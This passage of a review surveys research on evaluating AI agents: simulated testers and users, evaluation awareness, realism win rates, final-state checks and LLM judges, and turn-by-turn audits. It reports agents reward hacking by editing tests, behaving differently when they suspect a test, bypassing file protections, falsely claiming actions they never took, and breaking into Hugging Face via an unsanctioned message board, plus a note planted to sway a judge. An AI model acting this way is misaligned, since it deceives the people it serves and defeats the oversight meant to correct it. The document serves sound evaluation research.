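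In the conversations without a breach, scores settled towards refusal in later rounds. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the targets were recognising a persistent attacker and becoming more resistant. But a weakening tester would produce the same pattern, and this one had already been shown to weaken as conversations got longer. Separating the two explanations would require scoring the tester's messages as well as the target's replies.

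Even a tester that stays on task may be unsuitable for testing a particular behaviour. Gupta and colleagues took models with no special instructions and made second versions of them by adding a system prompt that gave each an odd habit, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. A good test should score the second version much higher for that habit. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote one set of scenarios, four models ran them as testers, and Opus 4.1 judged all the results. For growing enthusiasm, the two versions' scores were about 6 points apart on the 10-point scale with three of the testers and about 1 point apart with GPT-5. Anyone who had used only GPT-5 as the tester would have wrongly concluded that the habit barely existed.

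Gupta and colleagues found GPT-5 particularly good at simulating complex technical settings, and Opus 4.1 better at drawing out behaviour in conversation. Researchers should therefore name the tester and its settings when they publish rates. A planted habit like this one also lets researchers check that a tester can find a behaviour before they report its absence.

### Simulated users who are too helpful

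In tests of ordinary customer service, the tester only has to behave like a customer, but it can also make mistakes. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model playing the user, on 375 tasks from the *τ-bench* family. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, depending on which model played the user. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, a judge found that the user had broken its instructions.

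The simulated user's most common fault was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This hardly changed the agent's success rate, but it reduced the number of tool calls in successful conversations by about one on average, which a final-state check does not detect. In the shop, a customer who gives full identification and an order number at the start removes most of the test of whether the agent remembers to ask for them. *ARGUS* (2026) found the same problem with other simulators, whose shortcuts often led to the correct final state even though the user had not followed the intended process.

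Results differ on how much it matters which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two versions of Claude Sonnet as the user. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found much less variation, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points on one success measure and 1.4 on another. Its manual check of 312 replies found only 4 faulty ones. Even so, the first measure was 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5, a gap large enough to reverse the order of two closely matched agents.

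Simulated users are also easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when things went wrong. A benchmark whose simulated user has no special instructions therefore applies less pressure than real customers do.

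### When the agent notices the test

*Evaluation awareness* is the target agent's recognition that it is being tested. If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how safe it is in use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates clues in the environment, such as a customer who talks unnaturally or a tool that gives inconsistent results, from clues in the task itself. An agent that finds proof of a crime and an open channel to the press may well suspect a test, however realistic the files are, but testers can't remove that situation because it is what the test is meant to examine.

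Anthropic made two changes in Petri 2.0 to reduce the environmental clues. It rewrote the seed instructions by hand, adding specific names and background so that the tester had less to invent, and moving opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation. It also added a second model that checks each of the tester's messages and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. This filter is off by default in Petri 3.0. Anthropic tried both changes on ten target models, with two testers and three judges.

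On Claude models, the two changes together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. The filter alone reduced it by 37.2% and the rewritten seeds alone by 21.7%. These are relative reductions, so 47.3% would take a score of 0.20 to about 0.11. For most models, rates of misbehaviour stayed about the same, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some agents had missed or ignored the opportunities, which were now harder to spot, and this is a likely reason for the drop. A lower misbehaviour score could therefore mean only that the agent never reached the part of the scenario meant to tempt it.

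Studies have reached different conclusions about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) collects the results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that awareness had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. Aranguri and a colleague (2026) found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested. The effect probably depends on the model and the behaviour, so a small effect in one study doesn't justify ignoring awareness in another.

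### Why silence is weak evidence

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search the transcript for places where the agent says it might be in a test. Petri 2.0 used this measure, and Anthropic tuned its changes against it. An agent that says so has probably noticed the test, but the search misses any agent that notices without saying so.

Models do not always write down what influences them, and in the transcripts that Ahlqvist and colleagues studied, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes provided neither their reasoning nor a summary of it. Training can also change how models behave in tests without the models writing anything about it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, after training on documents about how evaluations work, models scored as safer on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning a test.

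*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to make such silence measurable. The model prints a particular marker whenever it believes it is being tested, and never mentions the test in words. A judge reading the transcript has no reason to connect the marker with testing, but the researchers know what it means, so they can use it to check whether another method detects the awareness that a text search would miss.

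The 47.3% figure is ambiguous because the changes may have made agents less suspicious, or may partly have removed the clues they tend to comment on. Anthropic expected more realistic tests to reduce unspoken awareness as well, but said it did not yet have concrete evidence of how much.

### Realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, use a measure that doesn't depend on what the agent volunteers. They show a judge two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. They then repeat the comparison with the same test transcript and each of N real ones. The *realism win rate* is

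W = (number of comparisons in which the judge ranks the test as more realistic) / N.

If a test transcript beats 5 of 25 real ones, W is 20%. If the judge could not tell tests from real use, W would average about 50%.

Asking a judge which of two transcripts is more realistic largely cancels out any general tendency to rate transcripts as tests, because the judge has to pick one. This tendency can distort ratings of single transcripts. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate transcripts one at a time, it sometimes rated real coding sessions as tests with high confidence. A judge that does this would give a realistic test a low rating too.

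Their main experiment used five scenarios in which a coding agent has to fix a bug so that a set of software tests will pass. One test is impossible to pass, and the user has told the agent not to change any of them. An agent that edits the tests anyway is *reward hacking*, which means meeting the measure of success without doing the work. The researchers ran each scenario 10 times and compared every transcript with 25 sessions from the first author's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The average win rate was 4.6% with ordinary Petri, and it rose to 32.8% when they gave the tester real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. The judge had often recognised the ordinary versions as tests because they looked "too clean", and it did so much less often after the change.

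Sonnet 4.5, which was also the target, did not cheat at a significantly different rate in the more realistic tests. This is mildly reassuring about the older tests, but it covers only one model and one kind of cheating. At a win rate of 32.8%, the more realistic tests also still contain plenty of clues that they are tests, and Kissane and colleagues note that some models may change their behaviour only when they are almost certain that nobody is testing them.

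Real materials helped much less when the task itself was suspicious. In another scenario, the agent can prevent its own shutdown and learns that a newer model is about to replace it. The win rate stayed near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario to be more plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding real materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%.

For a scenario like this, 50% may be the wrong standard. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 consistently ranked real conversations about harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. A faithful copy of a harmful conversation would therefore lose most of its comparisons with ordinary sessions. The agent may also suspect a test in actual use. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 real harmful messages, both raised the possibility that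 they were being tested about 1% of the time.

The result also depends on the judge. In one experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, each target model judged its own tests, and ordinary Petri had a win rate of 66% with Haiku 4.5, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7. The more capable models were far better at spotting the test, so a method that fools one model may not work on its successor.

Ahlqvist and colleagues treat spoken awareness as a lower bound on what the agent has noticed, and the win rate as closer to an upper bound. The judge knows that one of its two transcripts is a test and can compare it with a real one. An agent in the middle of a task has neither advantage, and may never consider whether it is being tested.

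### Making tests harder to recognise

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to raise the win rate by using more computation on every message. In *critique refinement*, the tester drafts its next action, and a copy of the target model explains what makes the draft look like a test. The tester revises the draft, and the copy chooses the more realistic version. In the main setup, each of four drafts went through this cycle twice, and the results then competed in a knockout contest.

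Their second method, called Dish, runs the target inside the real software people use with it, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. Meridian Labs explains that the tester doesn't have to invent a system prompt or tools, because the software supplies its own. The table shows the realism win rates, with each target as the judge. The two columns for standard Petri differ because the coding scenarios are a separate set.

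| Target | Standard Petri | With critique refinement | Standard Petri, coding only | With Dish, coding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Every rate went up, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognised the test more than 90% of the time. Dish's gains were statistically significant only with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Strange tasks do not explain all of the remaining gap. When the researchers began tests with the first message of real coding sessions and compared each test with the original session, neither method alone got Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%.

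Making the tests more realistic also made them drift from their seed instructions. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5, whose score for following the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 took the test's purpose into account in only about 9% of its criticisms of the drafts, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. A target that helps write its own test could also make the test easier. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but did not study it.

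The more realistic tests also brought out different behaviour. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the targets and fell for GPT-5.5. In ordinary tests, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator when it found evidence of wrongdoing and had no human to turn to. The realistic tests applied less pressure and usually left somebody to contact, so GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with that person. Its lower score does not show that it would behave well in the original situation. Opus 4.8's score rose partly because the realistic tests involved longer stretches of work, during which it sometimes reported actions it had not taken, as the shop's agent did in turn 4.

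Testers could also use extra computation to make more attempts. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave ordinary Petri 235 turns to spread over several branches, which took about as much computation as critique refinement. The worst branch was more concerning than what critique refinement produced on average, but the tests were less realistic. The researchers recommend more attempts for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, which seldom appear to game their tests. They recommend more realism for anyone who worries that a model is gaming its tests.

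### Starting from a real session

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, take a real coding session from a public collection, cut it at a natural point and let a tester continue it for up to three exchanges, so most of the conversation is real. The judge reads everything but scores only what the agent does after the cut. Lim and Neo applied three scenarios to 100 sessions with three agents, for a total of 900 tests.

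The realism win rate was 0.42 on a sample of 90 tests drawn from 10 sessions. The original sessions scored 0.43 against the same set of real transcripts, a better standard than an assumed 50%. Tests that Petri built from scratch for the same scenarios scored 0.29. In 5 of the 900 runs, the agents said they were unsure whether they were being tested, a lower rate than the 1 in 100 for the unaltered sessions.

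This success is partly due to the design, because much of each transcript the judge saw was real. The judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small model that also played the tester, and a stronger judge might have noticed more. The judge's leniency may also partly explain why the tests built from scratch scored so much higher here than in Kissane and colleagues' work. All the sessions came from Claude Code, but the agents under test were Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an agent might notice that the earlier replies were not its own. The scan for evaluation awareness would not detect this.

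A realistic test can still be ambiguous. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. The three agents bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs, but they may have thought it was a fault. Lim and Neo repeated the runs with an explicit rule against changing protected files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then never bypassed the protection, so their first results mostly measured how they interpreted an error message. Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 runs.

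In another scenario, the system rejects the agent's own login while a colleague's valid login sits in a nearby file. The agents used the colleague's login in only 1 to 6 of 100 runs. But in some of the other runs, they never ran a command that would have revealed the login, because the tester was told not to force the situation. Petri 2.0 had the same problem with its better-hidden opportunities. The rate would be more informative if it counted only the runs in which the agent found the login and could choose whether to use it.

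## Should a judge score the end result or everything the agent did?

The shop's agent passes a final-state check, but a judge reading the whole trajectory finds three failures. Both verdicts are right because the check covers the shop's money and records, while the judge examines what the agent told the customer and which rules it followed.

| Failure | Effect on the database | Evidence that reveals it |
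|---|---|---|
| Turn 2: invented exception | None | The reply and the shop's policy |
| Turn 3: order details disclosed without an identity check | None | The reply, the tool log and the policy |
| Turn 4: false report of an escalation | None | The reply and the tool log |

A judge that reads the transcript can also miss a failure. If the agent had given in at turn 5, paid the refund and wished the customer a pleasant day, the judge could easily mistake the friendly ending for success, but the final-state check would fail the agent. An agent that can change real records therefore needs both a final-state check and a judge that reads the transcript.

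### Failures that leave a clean final state

*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for violations of business rules in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. τ²-bench has customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The paper's tool collects rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and adds others that a language model would expect in that line of business. It turns each rule into a test with a starting situation, a request and the required behaviour. A simulated user then tries to get the agent to break the rule.

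The tool produced 551 rules. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke 89 of them and agents running on Qwen-3.8-Flash broke 121, counting only violations that the researchers confirmed by hand. In about 60% of the runs with a violation, the final state alone could not have revealed it.

The 60% is a share of runs, not of distinct bugs. The runs came from tests designed to provoke violations, for example by having the user consent to a change before the agent has listed the details. Many of the rules concern confirmations, disclosures or the order of steps, which often leave no mark on a database. The figure therefore shows that such failures are easy to produce, but it doesn't measure how many a final-state check would miss in ordinary use.

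A final-state check can miss even violations that change the database. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks the airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds it and charges Bob's card. The check would catch this only if its designer had specified that the reservation should stay unchanged. The designer might not think of it, because neither the agent's instructions nor its tool descriptions require the person asking to own the reservation.

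Sometimes an agent's conduct matters far more than its score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an attempt to get answer keys to do well on a test that scores only outcomes. The independent evaluator METR gave a different motive in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents' scores could not have revealed any of this, and choosing between the two accounts of the motive requires examining what the agents did and wrote.

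### Good results that a fixed check rejects

Final-state checks also fail agents that did nothing wrong, usually because the designer wrote down only one right result and the agent reached another. If the shop's policy allowed either a refund or store credit, a check for a refund would fail an agent whose customer chose the credit.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) measured this problem for agents that use a web browser. Six experts reviewed 1,302 trajectories from five benchmarks. For each one, they recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. Where two experts labelled the same trajectory, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time. Lù and colleagues compared the experts' labels with the verdicts of the benchmarks' own rules and of 12 LLM judges.

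Precision in this study is the share of passed trajectories that the experts also considered successful. The benchmarks' rules had a precision of 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the trajectories that the experts considered successful. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, passed 83.1% of those trajectories, but its precision was only 69.8%. By these figures, the rules would report about a third fewer successes than the experts did, and the judge about a fifth more.

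Whether it is worse for a judge to pass a failed run or fail a successful one depends on how the verdicts will be used. A developer who wants to train a model on successful trajectories should prefer high precision, because every failure the judge passes becomes a bad training example. On a public leaderboard, strict rules may penalise agents that find valid solutions the designers did not expect.

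### 2,160 conversations scored four ways

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared the methods on customer-service conversations. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from April 2025, acted as agents on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, for a total of 2,160 conversations. Im scored each conversation in four ways:

- **Benchmark check.** A program compares the final database and the required actions with the correct ones.
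- **Judge.** GPT-4.1 mini reads the messages and tool calls and passes or fails the conversation.
- **Judge with policy.** The same judge also receives the company's full policy.
- **Write rule.** A short program asks whether the task called for a change to the database (a *write*) and whether the agent made one. It fails the conversation if the answers differ.

When the judge read the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark check on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

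Disagreement doesn't show which verdict is wrong, so Im and a colleague each labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the automatic scores. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden write, such as cancelling a reservation when the policy didn't allow it. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. It had seen only shortened transcripts, but with the full text it still passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it.

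Im also tried two stronger judges on the labelled conversations. The table gives the results with full transcripts. Its third column covers every case in which the people thought the agent had wrongly changed the database or wrongly failed to change it.

| Method | Forbidden writes caught (of 11) | Wrong write decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
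| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Write rule | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark check | 11 | 40 | 9 |

The write rule's perfect score on forbidden writes follows from how Im defined them. Im counted a conversation among the 11 if people judged the write decision wrong and the agent had made a write that the task did not call for, and the rule flags every write that the task did not call for. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test, and the rule missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the task did call for a write and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The rule would pass a refund of the wrong amount, for example.

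The policy hardly affected the GPT-4.1 judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol far too strict. With the policy, Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which people had found nothing wrong. Without the policy, it was more balanced but missed 6 of the forbidden writes. A judge's leniency therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a judge that gives the same verdict on repeated runs may still be wrong.

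These results support the arrangement in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, where the judge cannot overrule the programmed checks. The write rule is easy enough to add to almost any evaluation, but somebody must specify in advance when a write is correct. Benchmark tasks include that information. In a live shop, a refund request calls for a write 20 days after the purchase but not after 45, so a program would have to look up the purchase date first.

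The paper also gives a rate of 11.1% for forbidden writes, which is separate from the count of 11 labelled conversations. Im ran most of the experiment with safeguards that reviewed each write before the agent made it. The 11.1% comes from the 540 conversations without safeguards, where the write rule found 60 forbidden writes, 58 of them in airline tasks. The 11 conversations come from the labelled sample, which includes conversations with and without safeguards. Neither count includes violations that leave the correct final state. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues (2026) that looked for such violations in the same airline tasks and found them in 8 to 17% of the tool calls that change data.

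Because of its human labels, the study is much better evidence about forbidden writes than about failures on the way to a good result. The two labellers at first agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of conversations. They then decided to judge compliance by the final state and ignore any mistakes the agent had corrected. Their agreement rose to 74%, but kappa stayed at about 0.31.

### Mistakes on the way to a good result

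*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) studied those failures by planting mistakes in correct runs. In a simulated support desk, a script handles every request perfectly, and a program then introduces one fault. In one type of fault, the agent refunds the right amount but never checks whether the customer is eligible, and its final reply is identical to the one in the clean run. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, and 175 of the faulty runs still ended in the correct refund or escalation.

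Im summarises the result as judges finding 45% of defects when the final answer was correct. The figure comes from just one judge, Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The same judge also flagged 33% of the clean runs. To separate detection from general suspicion, Mohammadi compared each faulty run with the clean run it came from, using a measure called *paired discrimination*:

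Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged).

When faults left the outcome correct, the judge flagged the runs only about 5 percentage points more often than the clean originals (Δ = 0.048), so most of the 45% did not come from detecting the faults.

The same model did much better when it received the full trajectory and was told to check each step. It flagged 77% of the faults with a correct outcome and none of the 100 clean runs. A further experiment showed that both changes mattered. On the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, a judge that saw only the reply could not tell faulty runs from clean ones, whatever its instructions. A judge that saw every step reached a Δ of 0.69 when told to judge only the reply, and 1.00 when told to check each step. Even when told to judge only the reply, it flagged every refund that skipped the eligibility check or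 paid the wrong amount, but it mostly ignored smaller faults, such as looking up the order a second time instead of reading the policy.

A good result therefore doesn't have to make a judge lenient. But planted mistakes may be easier to find than an agent's own. Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B run the support desk itself in 60 conversations. A program found that 13 of them failed, all because the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded as if the problem was solved.

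### Loops, side effects and progress

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer judges on 292 of the AgentRewardBench trajectories, using Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. When these judges passed a trajectory, it was a real success 77 to 89% of the time, but they passed only 35 to 65% of the real successes. They erred towards strictness, the opposite of Im's GPT-4.1 judges. Missing evidence may explain some of this, because the judges saw no screenshots and, when the final page was long, only part of it.

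The same judges detected loops well and side effects badly. Subramanian reports *F1* scores of 84 to 90% for loops and 27 to 34% for side effects. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. Only 19 of the trajectories had side effects, so the exact figures are uncertain, but GPT-4o mini also did badly on side effects in the original study. When it reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time.

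A likely reason is that a judge can spot a loop from the trajectory alone, but recognising a side effect requires knowing which actions the task needed. This is a serious gap for a shop. An agent might place the right order but also overwrite the customer's saved address, and a judge asked only about the order would probably not flag the change. Comparing the whole database before and after the conversation would catch such changes better than most judges would.

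Wang and colleagues wanted a more detailed account of what an agent did. They tested agents on computer tasks that are done with a mouse and keyboard and can take hundreds of steps. An outcome score gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first stage and to one that fails at the last, so the researchers divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. For each step in a set of trajectories, people recorded which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

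The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, was almost as accurate as a second person at deciding whether the agent had completed a subgoal (94.1% against 95.6%). It did much worse at deciding whether a step made progress, scoring 74.7 against the person's 94.1 on a version of F1 that weights "yes" and "no" equally. It scored 61.9 against 91.6 on whether a subgoal was possible at all. People marked 15.3% of cases as impossible, but the judge marked only 5.1%. With reasoning turned off, it marked 9.7%, so extra reasoning made it more likely to judge a subgoal possible.

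Some of this difficulty comes from the questions themselves. A step that adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug could reasonably be labelled as progress or not, and the human labellers also agreed with one another less often on progress and feasibility. Only GPT-5.6 models served as judges, because the others could not handle hundreds of screenshots in one request. On this evidence, a judge can be trusted to confirm which milestones were reached but not to assess each step. Scoring each step does reveal wasted effort that an outcome score misses. In one task, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions.

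### What the judge needs to see

A judge needs much the same evidence that Im's human labellers received: the policy, the customer's situation, the full transcript, every tool call meant to change data (with its result), and a record of whether a change took effect. The labellers did not receive the automatic scores or the benchmark's correct answers.

A judge that doesn't see the tool results and the changes they caused can miss faults that don't show in the conversation. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of agents with planted bugs, in which the judge saw only the conversation traces. On average, the tests exposed 28 of the 32 agents with faulty instructions, but only 17 of the 29 with faulty tools. The agent often ignored the tool's wrong value and worked out the right one from the context, so the conversation looked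 normal.

Cutting long tool results to save space can remove the one line a judge needs. One of Im's safeguards used a model to approve each write, but gave it only the first 800 characters of every message. In one conversation, the order's status began at character 950. The model rejected a legitimate change five times, and its stated reason for the last four rejections was that the conversation did not confirm the status. But full transcripts don't make a weak judge reliable, as GPT-4.1 mini's results showed.

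The policy is the hardest part to supply well, since GPT-5.6 Sol marked most of the correct conversations as failures when it was given the complete document. Quan and colleagues break the policy into smaller questions. For each test, their tool selects the rules that apply to the situation and uses a program to check whatever a program can. The judge decides the rest and must quote the transcript to support each verdict. If a program can't find the quotation in the transcript, the question stays undecided.

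This seems a promising way to avoid Sol's excessive strictness, because the judge no longer has to work out which parts of a long policy apply. But it depends on having the right rules. Quan and colleagues checked their 551 rules and found that 12% were incorrect, and an incorrect rule can make a sound conversation look like a violation.

### When the agent vouches for itself

Agents usually end by saying that they have done what the customer wanted, and the judge reads this claim along with the rest of the run. In one type of planted fault, Mohammadi added an invented sentence, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", to the final reply of an otherwise perfect run. No tool result mentioned a subscription, and the desk's written procedure, which the judge was given, allows the agent to state only what its tools support. The step-checking judge checked all six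 steps, found them in order and cleared the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

There were four such sentences. The judge always caught the one that apologised and promised a voucher, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. The judge was a small model and four sentences are a narrow test, but the result shows that a judge can check every action and still accept the agent's unsupported claims about what it did.

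Subramanian tested more direct attempts to influence a judge by adding messages to wrong answers. One was a note to the evaluator saying that somebody had verified the answer against the reference solution. All the judges had instructions to ignore such claims. The note reversed at most 2.3% of the correct verdicts by Haiku 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. Haiku's accuracy rose, apparently because the note made it more suspicious of the answer. But the note reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts by Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. Among 14 *decision models*, which return probabilities without writing text and are cheap to run as judges, the share of correct verdicts reversed ranged from 0 to 49%.

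These were single answers with an obvious appeal to the evaluator. A judge has less reason to suspect an ordinary false statement at the end of a long and mostly competent trajectory, so a judge that resists the note may still miss a false report.

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) recommends checking the agent's claims against the record of its trajectory. In the shop, a judge could list every action the agent claimed to have taken, and a program could then look for a successful tool call to match each one. It would find none for the escalation in turn 4.

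## How does a turn-by-turn audit work, and do judges find the right turn?

A judge that has read a whole trajectory can still report a single grade, and a developer who sees only "fail" can't tell whether to fix the refund rule, the identity check or the escalation tool. A *turn-level audit* is a list with one entry per turn, which gives a label and the passage of the transcript that supports it. Bousetouane (2026), in *ProofAgent Harness*, an open-source system for testing agents under pressure, uses four labels in experiments with 25-turn conversations. For the shop's agent, they could have these meanings:

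- **Pass.** The agent handles the turn correctly and gives its grounds.
- **Unanchored pass.** The agent does the right thing without stating its grounds, for example by refusing without naming a rule.
- **Soft failure.** The agent makes a mistake that has not yet harmed anyone.
- **Hard failure.** The agent breaks a rule or misleads the customer about something it has done.

| Turn | Label | Supporting passage |
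|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | "We can only refund purchases within 30 days" |
| 2 | Soft failure | "We do sometimes make exceptions" |
| 3 | Hard failure | An order lookup in the tool log, with no identity check before it |
| 4 | Hard failure | "I've escalated your case", with no escalation call in the log |
| 5 | Unanchored pass | "I'm afraid I can't refund this order" |

Some of these labels are debatable. A stricter shop would call turn 2 a hard failure, because a customer may rely on an invented exception. The rubric has to settle such cases in advance.

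An audit that checks one rule at a time also needs a fifth label, *not applicable*, for turns that don't test the rule. Only turn 3 tests the rule about identity checks. If the judge marks the other four turns as passes, the agent appears to have followed the rule 80% of the time, although it broke the rule on the only turn that tested it.

### From labels to a total

In ProofAgent Harness, each judge returns both a score and an audit, so no fixed formula links the two. An evaluator who wants a total that anyone can recompute needs a rule for combining the labels, and the choice of rule can change which conversation looks best. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point, an unanchored pass 0.9, a soft failure 0.5 and a hard failure 0. The table compares the shop conversation with a longer version containing 20 additional uneventful turns, and with a conversation of five soft failures.

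| Conversation | Share of turns passed | Worst turn | Average points | Total points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, 5 turns | 40% | Hard failure | 0.48 | 2.6 |
| Shop with 20 more passes | 88% | Hard failure | 0.90 | 2.6 |
| Five soft failures | 0% | Soft failure | 0.50 | 2.5 |

Padding a conversation with easy turns raises both the share of turns passed and the average. An agent could disclose a customer's order and still score 0.90 by being polite for another 20 turns. The worst-turn rule avoids this, but it can't distinguish one hard failure from ten. Adding up the points lost does distinguish them, and padding doesn't change the total. But a longer conversation gives the agent more chances to lose points, so totals are only comparable between tests of similar length. The weights are a policy decision. Here five soft failures lose almost as many points as the shop agent lost in its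 whole conversation, and a shop worried about privacy would probably want to deduct far more for a disclosure.

None of these rules helps when every turn is acceptable but the conversation as a whole is not. Suppose the shop lets its agent give a £10 credit whenever a customer complains. A customer who complains in five turns about a £50 purchase gets back the full £50, a refund that the 30-day rule forbids. Every turn passes, so the conversation gets full marks under every combining rule. A final-state check could catch the credits, but it would not catch an agent whose wording becomes a little more encouraging with each reply until the customer reasonably believes that a refund is coming. Bousetouane has judges read the completed conversation because single replies can hide failures such as gradual policy drift. The audit therefore needs at least one question about the whole conversation,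 such as how much the agent gave away in total or whether its last answer is consistent with its first.

### Judging a step before the outcome is known

The labels also depend on how much of the trajectory the judge can see. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), open models judged individual steps by customer-service and data-science agents. For each step, the judge saw what the agent had seen up to that point, the tools available and the agent's output. It did not see anything that happened later or its own earlier verdicts. Three professional annotators, who could see the full trajectories, then checked the errors the judges had flagged.

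| Judge | Flags | Right place and sound reasoning | Right place, poor reasoning | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

These percentages come from the published counts. The strongest judge's figures are slightly higher in the paper's summary, at about 88% for location and 65% for reasoning. More reasoning clearly helped GPT-OSS-120B, which flagged far fewer sound steps at high effort.

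The annotators reviewed only what the judges had flagged, so the study measures precision but not how many errors no judge flagged. The judges can still be compared with each other because they examined the same trajectories. Qwen3 had the smallest share of wrong flags, but it produced only 148 fully correct ones, against 250 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort. A developer who chose Qwen3 for its precision would have missed many real errors.

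A judge without hindsight has to give some steps the benefit of the doubt. Pisupati and colleagues told their judges to assume an agent would do what it said it would do next, unless the step was its last. If the shop's agent had said "I'll escalate this now" in turn 4, such a judge should have let the reply pass and could have caught the broken promise only in the following steps. Judges without hindsight can also object too quickly. In one example from the paper, a judge flagged a coding agent's reasonable intermediate step as an error.

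A judge that knows the outcome can make the opposite mistake and blame a turn where the agent did nothing wrong. If a customer mistypes an order number and the agent finds no order, for example, a judge looking for the cause of the failed conversation may blame the lookup. Whether the agent acted well depends on what it could have known at the time, but a developer looking for something to repair needs to know what happened afterwards. A safeguard that can stop an agent in the middle of a task has to work before the outcome is known.

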